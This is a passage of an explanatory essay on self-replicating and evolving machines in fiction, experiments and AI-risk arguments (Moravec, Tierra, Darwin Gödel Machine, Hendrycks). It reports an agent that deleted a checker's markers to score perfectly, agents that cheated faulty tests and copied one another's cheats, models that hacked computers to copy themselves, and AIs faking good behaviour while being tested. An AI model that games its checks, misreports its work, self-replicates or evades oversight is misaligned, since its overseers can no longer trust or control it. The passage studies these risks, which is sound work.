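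In *After Life*, minds trade memories and skills until the boundaries between them dissolve and "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". Selection then acts more on skills than on minds, since a useful skill can spread everywhere even if the mind that invented it no longer exists.

The larger the share of a mind's resources a luxury uses, the faster competition would eliminate it. Suppose two minds of equal size double whatever they invest in each cycle, but one spends one percent of its resources on music before investing the rest. The other will be ten times as large after about 229 cycles. If the music uses only a billionth of the first mind's resources, reaching that gap will take more than two billion cycles. Moravec expects machine minds to recreate human history in simulations, and his view that this would use very little of their resources helps his case.

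The machine minds would give up more by leaving the real Earth alone. The planet intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but it contains about half the matter in the four inner planets, and a single mind in need of metal could start dismantling it. Moravec told Platt that he didn't think humanity would last long once the minds in space wanted the planet. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

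### Why Moravec welcomed it

Moravec considers the robots that would succeed humans to be children of the mind. Parents hope that their children will go further than they did, so he does not see this succession as a defeat. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*, calls the machines "ourselves in more potent form". People should give them every advantage, he writes, and "bow out when we can no longer contribute", after a comfortable retirement.

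He had other reasons too. He thought modern life strains people and science doesn't come naturally to them, because they evolved to live in villages of about 200. Much of what each person learns is lost at death. He also believed that sooner or later an ice age, a disease, a large meteor or a change in the Sun would cause a disaster that humans couldn't survive in their present form. And he found thousands of years of "the same old human soap opera" rather dull, and expected machines to have far more interesting stories.

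Individuals could keep up with the machines by moving their minds into computers. In *After Life*, a robot surgeon scans the surface of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates the top layer. The patient presses a button to switch between the layer and the program, and notices no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

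Moravec also thought that nobody could stop the process, since each better robot benefits the people who make it and those who buy it. He told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". If he is right, people have a reason to prepare for successors, but no added reason to be pleased about them. His claim that the process can't be stopped also fits badly with his view that everything depends on how well people design the machines' laws.

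The argument from disasters is better, but it supports living in other places besides Earth, which tame machines could help people do without replacing them. Moravec would answer that human bodies are poorly suited to space. They may be, but protecting a body from vacuum and radiation is an engineering problem, which his superintelligent machines should be good at solving.

His view still has defenders. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), quoted Moravec's words about bowing out in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, and that they won't stop at the human level. He said the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time, so control will pass to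 AI or to people enhanced by it. This is roughly Moravec's argument, though Sutton leaves out the asteroids. Like Moravec, he argues that succession will happen, which leaves open whether it would be good.

### What the successors would keep

*Mind Children* appalled some early critics. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum considered it as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose called some of its ideas "horrific". The novelist Brad Leithauser liked the book but gave clearer reasons for worry. In his 1989 *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, he suggests that mortality shapes people so thoroughly that an immortal person might not be human. People who became immortal might no longer understand *Hamlet*, since readers approach it through their own uncertainty about death.

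Moravec could reply that every generation loses some of what its parents loved, but the comparison is weakened by the fact that human children inherit human nature without anyone designing it. Machines start with whatever their makers manage to put in, and by Moravec's account the Exes then keep changing themselves under competition. The surgery doesn't avoid this problem, because even if the patient's mind reaches the computer intact, it must then earn a living there, and *Pigs in Cyberspace* describes what it would have to give up.

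Moravec argues that decency would last because Exes can remember their dealings with billions of others, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. This is a good reason for Exes to deal honestly with each other, but not to be kind to anyone who has nothing to trade. Moravec writes that humans who wait too long before leaving Earth may routinely be eaten. He also asks why an ex-human would choose to become a psychopath. Perhaps hardly any would, but if ruthlessness gave an advantage, the few who did would grow at the others' expense.

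It is also unclear whether the successors would feel anything. Leithauser notices that Moravec first puts "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for signals in a robot's control program, then drops the marks as if the robot really felt them. According to Platt, Moravec holds that if a machine seemed conscious and said it was, nobody could prove it wasn't. But nobody could confirm the machine's claim either, and if the universe were full of machines that felt nothing, no one would be there to enjoy the interesting stories.

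Émile Torres, a philosopher who has criticized both Moravec and Sutton, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Moravec's comparison of robots to children implies that only final extinction is a loss. But parents who hope their children will surpass them don't usually expect to be displaced by them while still alive.

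Selection doesn't guarantee that the winners will be intelligent, let alone good. On Lem's Regis III, thinking used too much energy, and the flies outlasted the clever machines. Moravec told Platt that intelligence would be the most useful skill in space, which is plausible as long as minds compete by invention. But he also expects parasites to evolve, in both software and hardware. If a simple program could take memory from clever programs faster than they could defend it, his cyberspace might fill up with programs that only copy themselves.

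### Whether the competition has to continue

Moravec's plan for Earth relies on law to restrain competition, and he gives no strong reason why law should not also apply in space. Radio signals take only a few hours to cross the planetary part of the solar system, so the tame companies could inspect a laboratory in the asteroid belt. They could also require every company to shut down its stations before going bankrupt. He suggests extending the police rules into a planetary defense, but that would begin only after the wild minds had become a threat.

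The market in *Pigs in Cyberspace* needs some kind of law as well. A mind that owns its memory and a supply of sunlight need not sell anything, and could spend eternity listening to music unless others were free to take its property. If nobody protects property, unproductive minds are eaten, but so are productive ones that are bad at fighting. Whoever did protect it might also be able to protect Earth. Moravec expects little open war even without police, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". The same caution might let a slow mind survive next to faster ones if attacking it took a lot of energy.

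The first machine mind to get well ahead might end the competition by taking control of the solar system and allowing no rivals. Nick Bostrom later called such a single dominant power a singleton. Moravec's antitrust rules are meant to prevent this on Earth, and he expects space to remain diverse. Distance supports his view between the stars, where a message takes years and a colony could rebuild itself many times before new orders arrived. Within the solar system, one power could probably keep order. It could hold values that competition might have eliminated, such as leaving Earth alone, but people would have no other power to turn to if it decided not to.

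## What replicating and self-modifying programs have done in experiments

Since the 1960s, experimenters have let molecules and programs multiply under controlled conditions and recorded which ones left the most copies. These experiments are tiny compared with anything in the novels, but the experimenters know what they put in, so it is fairly easy to tell how much of the evolution happened without their help.

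### Molecules that lost their genes

In 1967 the American biologist Sol Spiegelman published an experiment that bears on Lem's claim that selection favors small, simple machines. He put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with the building blocks of RNA and the virus's replicase, the enzyme that copies its RNA. After a while he moved a small sample to a fresh tube of building blocks and replicase, and repeated this through 74 transfers. Molecules that were copied faster made up more of each tube, and therefore more of each sample.

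A shorter molecule takes less time to copy. The RNA shrank from about 4,200 units to a few hundred, which *Viruses and Evolution* describes as an extreme gene reduction. By the end it multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor, according to the review *Protein engineering*. It had lost all three of its original genes, including the one for the replicase, which it didn't need because Spiegelman supplied that enzyme. It kept the stretch that the enzyme recognizes, as *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* explains, because the enzyme would not have copied it otherwise.

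Besides shortening the RNA, selection made it more resistant to ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying. When Spiegelman's group added a little of the chemical, the RNA acquired three small changes within 25 transfers.

The result supports Lem in that the RNA dropped whatever its surroundings provided, much as the flies could do without the means to search for fuel. It doesn't show that small machines would beat large ones in a war, because the molecules never attacked each other. They also relied on Spiegelman for more than the flies get from their sun. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA did not copy itself. Spiegelman supplied the machinery of heredity, and the variation came from the enzyme's mistakes. He didn't pick out the short molecules, but his transfers favored whichever molecules were copied fastest.

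### Short programs in Tierra

Thomas Ray, an American ecologist, went further by using replicators that contain their own copying instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions, which finds its own beginning and end, reserves a space of that length and copies itself there. Each program gets a little processor time in turn. When the memory is 80 percent full, Tierra starts deleting programs, generally the oldest, though those that make many errors are deleted sooner. Ray also made copying unreliable by having Tierra flip one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3 to 8 percent of the first program's copies contained an error.

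Shorter programs soon appeared. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger.

How much this helps a short program depends on how Tierra divides processor time. Each program gets time in proportion to its length raised to a power, which Ray could adjust. If the power is 0, all programs get equal time and the 22-instruction program has its full sixfold advantage. If it is 1, the 80-instruction program gets 80/22 times as much time, and the advantage falls to 6 × 22/80, or about 1.65. On Regis III, the solar energy a cube catches grows as its mass to the power 2/3. With that power in Tierra, the short program would be about two and a half times as fast.

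Lem's argument therefore holds in a weaker form, but Tierra does not show that selection generally favors small programs. In long runs with the power set to 1, most programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a time and then abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800. When Ray favored long programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions.

### Parasites and cheats

Tierra's first parasites could arise from a single flipped bit. The ancestor uses short labels to mark the start of its copying routine and the end of its code, and the error made the first label identical to the second. The mutant therefore measured its length only up to the copying routine, as 45 instructions, and its offspring lacked that routine. These offspring, the parasites, could still reproduce because programs in Tierra can run, but not overwrite, each other's instructions. A parasite near an ancestor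 used the ancestor's routine to copy itself.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions that Tierra executed. That is only about ten generations, because a full memory holds about 375 ancestors and each takes a little over 800 steps to copy itself.

Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, and later a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, took over the processor of any parasite that used their copying routine and made it copy them instead. They drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Among these, a 61-instruction type evolved that could reproduce only next to others like itself, because neighbors passed control back and forth. Then 27-instruction cheats appeared between the neighbors and captured the processor as it passed.

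Cheats like those in Tierra are a serious problem for a cooperating swarm like Lem's. Cooperation evolves more easily among relatives, since the help goes to copies of the same instructions, but close relationship did not keep the cheats out of Tierra. A similar breakdown would be enough to produce a fly that avoided fighting.

Parasites don't necessarily destroy their hosts, though. When Ray put 45-instruction parasites and ancestors together, the two populations settled into a stable cycle, because a parasite can't reproduce without a host nearby. A fly that doesn't help defend the swarm has less to limit its spread if it can copy itself alone, so such flies could keep increasing until the swarm could no longer defend itself.

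Ray supplied heredity by writing the first replicator, and he supplied variation by making the copying unreliable. He also limited memory and processor time, but he gave the programs no goal and didn't design any of the parasites. He argued that selection by an experimenter's own criteria could never be as creative as selection without a set goal. He kept the programs on a simulated computer partly because self-copying programs that kept changing might be very hard to remove from real computers.

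### Replicators from random code

In the stories by Anderson, Rucker and Hogan, engineers build the first replicators and accidents change them afterward. Campbell's scientist Roal thought the first one had to be built, because a machine that could duplicate itself would never arise by chance.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with no replicator, only a simulated soup of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. The setup did not reward any particular result. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and then separated them again. Ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, which move two pointers, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or control a loop. The programs and their data share the same strings, so a program can overwrite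 itself and its partner.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. One was a short loop that copied a byte, moved both pointers and repeated. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, so the researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

Two years later, members of the group revised this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They used a test that detects the first replicator directly, without waiting for a takeover. When programs interacted, they tested about 5 million before finding a replicator. With purely random strings, it took 29 million, but only 450,000 when half the bytes were instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, but it matters afterward, because a replicator can spread only by overwriting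 other programs.

Even a working replicator does not always spread. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one into a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22 percent of runs. A lone replicator is the second string in its pair half the time, and the first string may destroy it. The first of Anderson's rafts to stay at sea would also have needed some luck, however good its design.

Roal was wrong about programs, at least in a favorable computer language. In a version of the language Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. But a single instruction in that language copies a byte, and von Neumann had warned that using parts that are too capable defines the problem away. In SUBLEQ, a language that can only subtract and jump, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write was 60 bytes long.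 No replicator arose by itself in SUBLEQ, even in a variant where 25 bytes are enough.

The experimenters thus supplied much of the mechanism of heredity by choosing a language that makes copying easy. They also fixed the number of strings, so a program could multiply only by replacing others, which was enough for selection to begin. Scrap metal has nothing like a copy instruction, so the experiment gives little reason to expect Dneprov's first crab to assemble itself.

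### Agents that rewrite their own code

The factories in Dick's "Second Variety" redesign the claws where nobody can see how they do it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that also relies on directed redesign but keeps a record of every change. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agents rewrite this program, while the language model stays the same. Each round goes as follows:

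1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts programming tasks from a benchmark, starting with ten and going on to more if it passes.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

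After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of real software problems from SWE-bench, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. One useful change let an agent view part of a file instead of the whole, and another had it try a task several times and choose the best attempt. The changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run, the SWE-bench score rose from 19 to 59.5 percent.

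Intelligent redesign still needed selection. A version that had no archive and always built on the latest working agent did worse, because a bad change held back every later agent. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents. These results support Moravec's argument that even clever designers make changes whose effects they can't foresee.

Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks, the rule for picking parents and the conditions for entering the archive, and the agents could not change any of them. A low score doesn't eliminate an agent, but it makes the agent less likely to become a parent. The agents are therefore "machines with a job", as Rudi says of the claws, and can only get better at the job their makers measure.

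The makers of a program may measure something other than what they want. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for not pretending to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect the pretense.

Later systems let programs do more of the redesign. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, surveyed in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rates an agent by the combined results of its descendants. If one agent scores 40 percent but its descendants average 35, while another scores 30 and its descendants average 45, the system is more likely to build on the second. This is closer to biological selection, in which an animal's strength matters only through its descendants, but the results still come from a benchmark. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also rewrite the procedure by which they improve themselves. This gives them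 more control over variation, but people still decide what counts as an improvement as long as they choose the tasks and do the scoring.

### Cheating by imitation

The most important change in Rucker's boppers spread because Ralph Numbers taught it to the others. AI agents can also spread behavior this way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to satisfy the faulty test.

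Only 7 percent of agents using one of OpenAI's models cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code and whether it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat pass, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A cheat could spread to nearly a whole team in one round, whereas the better gripper took 142 generations to spread to half the machines.

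Rejecting cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record also cheated, since they could still see a method in the rejected code. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbors without labels showing what the tests had accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

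The habit didn't carry over well to new agents, however. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, never changed, so a new conversation began without the habit, much as the offspring of von Neumann's automaton begin without their parent's damage. Cheating could become more permanent if developers trained later models on work that the faulty tests had accepted.

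Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

In these experiments the cheat multiplied while the number of agents stayed the same. Vaid supplied the variation in most of them by planting the first cheat. A faulty test, which passed cheats and failed correct code, supplied the selection. The agents themselves supplied the heredity by imitating what they saw. Cheating could also start without a planted example. In one set of teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty, mainly because they had been told in their instructions that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance.

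### Models that copy themselves to other computers

A language model is a file, so it can reproduce if it can copy that file to another computer and run it there. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, tests steps in this process, such as obtaining resources and setting up a copy. The five leading models first tested completed many of the steps but posed no credible threat of replicating on their own.

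Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, found that some models in tests could break into vulnerable computers and set up working copies, which could then do the same. The newest models succeeded far more often than those of a year earlier. The most successful, Claude Opus 4.6, copied the weights of a different, openly available model, so it did not strictly replicate itself.

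Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested models small enough to run on cheap household devices. These models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves but made mistakes combining them, while GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes a critic who objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The tests therefore show what models can do in easy conditions when told to spread, but not that they would try to spread unprompted or survive attempts to remove them.

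Copying is also not enough for evolution. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that copies its weights exactly has no heritable variation. Yudkowsky's perfectly copied nanomachines can't evolve for the same reason. Hintze therefore built tiny models that reproduce from a description, as von Neumann's automaton does. Each model writes a short program from memory. The computer runs this program to build a new model, then trains the new model to remember the program.

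In three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest failed to reproduce, one because a garbled file name kept the computer from finding the new model. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, to the program, an error in a comment did no harm and passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring. Selection could improve such models, but it also lowered their mutation rates, and a model that copied itself perfectly would stop evolving. Hintze supplied the first program and the computer that ran each description, while the variation came from the models' own memory errors. Reproducing by teaching offspring remains far too expensive for a large language model.

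A model with fixed weights might still pass on changes outside its weights. Nolan reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies, and the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. A single line of copies could improve this way without selection, by learning from its predecessors' mistakes, as Rucker's boppers do. But if different lines kept different notes, and the lines with better notes spread to more computers, the notes could evolve even though the weights never changed.

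## How these ideas reached arguments about AI risk

People warned about self-copying AI before any model could set up copies of itself on other computers. In 2017, AI researchers meeting at Asilomar, California, drew up a list of principles. One was that systems that rapidly improve or replicate themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". By 2020, according to Taylor and Dorin, more than 3,800 people had endorsed the list. A study for the European Parliament also warned that self-replicating robots, especially very small ones, might be hard to control.

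Such warnings sound like Dick or Lem, but the resemblance is weak evidence that anyone got them from fiction. Two people who think about self-copying machines will probably both worry about losing control of them, even if neither has read the other. They may also share a source, such as Darwin or von Neumann. Citations are much better evidence, and one of the first widely read essays on the danger has many.

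### Bill Joy's sources

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired*, describes how he came to take intelligent robots seriously. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. In one passage, the writer predicted that people would come to rely on machines' decisions until "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy turned the page and found that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument.

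Joy found Moravec's *Robot* around the same time, and he quotes it at length. Moravec compares robots to the placental mammals of North America, which displaced almost all of South America's marsupials after the isthmus of Panama rose. He argues that competing robot industries would likewise drive up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. The comparison is shaky, because later fossil studies suggest that many of the marsupials' large predatory relatives died out before their northern counterparts arrived. But the argument about prices doesn't depend on this comparison or on robots attacking people.

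Joy also reread Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and quoted its warning about gray goo. He thus brought both Moravec's and Drexler's ideas into the debate about AI risk by citing them directly. He drew his own conclusions from them, however, and rejected Moravec's comparison of robots to children, writing that they "would in no sense be our children". He encountered Samuel Butler's ideas second-hand, through the historian George Dyson's book *Darwin Among the Machines*, which takes its title from Butler's 1863 newspaper letter.

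Joy groups robots, nanotechnology and genetic engineering together because all three involve self-replication. A bomb explodes once, he writes, but "one bot can become many". He adds that nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, while these newer technologies might require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe.

Joy grouped genetic engineering with robotics and nanotechnology, but engineered organisms already copy themselves and evolve, whereas nobody in 2000 had a robot or a nanomachine that could do either. He expected Drexler's assemblers to become possible within about twenty years, and they still aren't. He proposed giving up the most dangerous research in all three fields, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He recognized that this would be harder to verify than the weapons ban, because companies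 would be developing the new technologies for sale.

Joy says little about selection. His clearest examples of evolution are bacteria that resist antibiotics and mosquitoes that resist DDT. He writes that an intelligent robot could make "evolved copies of itself", but doesn't say what would vary among the copies or which would survive. He mainly passed on the fear of uncontrolled copying.

### What competition might remove

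The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on selection in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He argues against the assumption that evolution tends to produce more valuable forms of life, and describes two scenarios in which it doesn't.

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, minds that run on computers keep replacing parts of themselves with standard modules, because the modules use fewer resources, until the economy is extremely productive but nobody in it is conscious. In the second, minds remain conscious, but competition eliminates play, art, conversation and love because minds that only work grow faster. Bostrom thinks some of these pleasures may have evolved as displays that show ability by using up resources, like a peacock's tail. A future mind might prove its abilities with less effort, for instance by letting others inspect it, and would then have no need for such displays.

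The first scenario closely resembles Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace", in which a human mind trades away its parts to pay for its memory. Bostrom knew Moravec's work, since he had cited it, along with Drexler's and Joy's, in a paper on existential risks two years earlier. Influence is therefore likely, but the citation doesn't show that he took this particular idea from Moravec.

Bostrom also distinguishes between losing a share of total wealth and becoming poorer. Suppose people who enjoy life own half of everything, and minds that only work own the other half. If those minds multiply their wealth tenfold, the first group's share falls to about 9 percent, but its members are no poorer. They are in danger only if the others can take what they have, or bid up the price of something they need, as in Moravec's passage about robot industries.

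Bostrom's solution is coordination by a singleton, a single dominant power that could change which kinds of mind prosper, for example by taxing those that had given up everything except work. The singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. But it would have to be in place before any competitors got out of its reach, and to last, because selection would resume as soon as it failed.

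### Hendrycks's argument, step by step

The fullest case that selection will shape AI comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be many different AIs, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to their own purposes.
2. New AIs will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs, and AIs can imitate each other.
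3. Some AIs will spread more than others.
4. Competition will push companies and governments to give AIs more decisions and to check them less.
5. Traits that help an AI spread include appearing more useful than it is, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence.
6. In nature, animals often cooperate because they are related or can return favors, but people aren't related to AIs and will have little to offer advanced ones.
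7. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and people may lose control of how later AIs develop.

The first three steps are the conditions for selection, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Hendrycks defines heredity very loosely. An AI doesn't have to copy itself, or even pass on its weights, as long as the next AI resembles it. This makes the conditions so easy to meet that car designs meet them too, and he lists these among ten examples of evolution, along with languages and musical genres. Showing that AIs evolve in this sense doesn't show that they will become dangerous, and Hendrycks accepts that the real question is how strong the selection will be.

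Hendrycks also gives "selfish" a special meaning: any behavior that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends anything. He compares this to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without malice, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. An AI that takes over someone's job also counts as selfish under this definition, and by the same standard so does a washing machine that replaces a laundress. The broad definition makes his conclusion easier to prove and also less alarming.

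The danger arises at the fifth step. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI not to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it should usually do better. If such AIs win 5 percent more business each round, but inspectors catch and withdraw one in every 21 of them per round, their advantage disappears (1.05 × 20/21 = 1). If inspectors catch more than that, the law-abiding AIs do better.

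But inspection also selects among the cheats. If inspectors catch 20 percent of the careless ones and only 2 percent of the careful ones, the careless ones die out, while the ratio of careful cheats to honest AIs still grows by almost 3 percent per round. Starting from one in a thousand, careful cheats would make up half the population after about 240 rounds. Inspectors would have to get better at detecting them, and wouldn't know how many they had missed.

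How soon this matters depends on the length of a generation. Hendrycks expects AIs eventually to modify themselves thousands of times an hour. At one generation an hour, a variant with the better gripper's 5 percent advantage would grow from one in a thousand to half the population in six days. At two generations a year, closer to the rate at which a company replaces its main model, it would take 71 years. An AI that attracted twice as many customers as its rivals in each generation would take about ten generations, or five years at that same pace. The fast version of the argument therefore requires machines to have already taken over their own redesign.

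He argues from history that competition has already reduced developers' control over their systems. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. AlphaZero taught itself chess twenty years later, and language models pick up abilities that their developers didn't plan. These examples are good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish.

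Hendrycks's reference list of 87 works includes nothing by Butler, Dick, Lem, Drexler or Moravec. It does include George Price's 1970 paper, which Yudkowsky also uses, and both writers end up asking how strong the selection would be. Hendrycks cites Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, which repeats much of the 2004 argument, but only to say that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do badly among competitors.

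Moravec's ideas appear in the paper as a position Hendrycks opposes. He criticizes technologists who would welcome AI as humanity's heir, including Richard Sutton, who quoted Moravec in a talk later the same year. Hendrycks argues that evolution isn't a force for good and that endless competition would be bad for the AIs as well.

The argument soon reached a wider audience in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), whose section on natural selection draws heavily on the earlier paper. Hendrycks was one of its three authors, so the overview is not independent confirmation of the argument.

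### Whether developers are breeders

The main reply is that people choose which AIs to build and keep, much as breeders choose animals. People bred sheepdogs from wolves, though the wolves that kept hunting for themselves stayed dangerous. If customers want AIs that are honest and easy to switch off, selection should favor those traits no matter how strong the competition is.

Breeding can change behavior quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding only the foxes least afraid of people. After ten generations, 18 percent of the pups sought human company, and after twenty, 35 percent did.

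The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this reply in "The Selfish Machine?" (2025). They argue that a process becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent planners direct it, and that AI development so far is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. A competitive market could therefore favor obedient AIs. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

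Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. His strongest answer is that an AI may understand that it is being selected. Unlike a fox being bred for tameness, an AI that recognizes a test can fake good behavior until the test is over. He also points out that one careful developer can't stop another from selling a more ruthless product, and that people may depend on an AI too much to withdraw it, a point Kaczynski also made.

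Hendrycks's remaining answer is that breeders aren't really free. Companies choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he sees no useful difference between artificial and natural selection, and concludes that nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He is right that competition constrains breeders. Those who wanted to win dog shows unintentionally produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. But bulldogs are also gentle, because buyers wanted gentle dogs. Competition among breeders makes animals fit what buyers and judges reward, so whether competition among AI companies makes AIs dangerous depends on what customers reward and how well they can check for it. Hendrycks leaves out the customers' role when he drops the distinction between artificial and natural selection.

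Experiments from 2026 partly support both sides. In Vaid's teams, cheating spread from agent to agent without any developer choosing it, which fits Hendrycks's view that AIs can inherit behavior by imitation. But one company's model never cheated, so a developer can apparently breed out a fault, at least if a test can detect it.

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a related argument that doesn't depend on AIs being selfish. They note that governments and companies have a reason to look after people's interests because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens, and any country or company that limits its use of AI for the sake of its people may fall behind. Competition here selects among institutions, so this could happen even if every AI were perfectly obedient. The breeding reply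 doesn't answer this argument, because the breeders themselves change.

### What Lem can have caused

Language limited Lem's influence. *The Invincible* came out in English in 1973, translated from the German version. *Summa Technologiae* had Russian and German editions within about a dozen years, but no complete English edition until 2013. Brown says this delay is why the book had made so little impression on English readers. It therefore can't have had much effect on Joy's essay or Bostrom's paper, unless Joy or Bostrom knew it in another language or at second hand.

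The delay doesn't explain everything, because English readers could buy *The Invincible* before Drexler or Moravec published their books, and *Golem XIV* from 1984. AI researchers did read some Lem. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett put three of his pieces in *The Mind's I* (1981), a popular anthology about minds and machines. But those pieces are about artificial people and simulated worlds, which suggests interest in a different part of his work.

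Where Lem and later writers agree, they often had the same starting point. Lem took his intelligence amplifier from Ashby. In 1965, a year after the *Summa*, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good had worked with Alan Turing during the war and belonged to the same discussion club as Ashby, so he could have come to the subject without Lem. Hendrycks cites Good on self-improvement.

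*The Invincible* resembles Hendrycks's argument because its machines do terrible harm without wanting to. But the fly-like machines on Regis III outlast the clever ones because they are simple, whereas Hendrycks expects selection to produce AIs that outthink us. Anyone who had taken the argument from Lem would have had to explain why selection would favor intelligence in AIs when it favored simplicity in the novel.

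### What Dick can have caused

Dick wrote in English, so language was no obstacle, but Joy doesn't mention him. Joy mentions other fiction, including Isaac Asimov's robot stories, *Star Trek*'s Borg, a Frank Herbert novel about an engineered plague, and Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*, in which a new form of ice freezes the oceans. He also writes that stories of robots "replicating or mutating to escape" their makers' ethical rules are well established in books and films. Dick helped establish such stories, so he may have influenced Joy through other people's work, but nobody could measure how much.

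Taylor and Dorin connect the self-designing machines of Wright, Campbell and Dick with the current worry about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. The ideas are similar, but researchers cite Good as their source. In fiction, Campbell had the idea before Dick. In his story "The Machine" (1935), people on a distant planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself.

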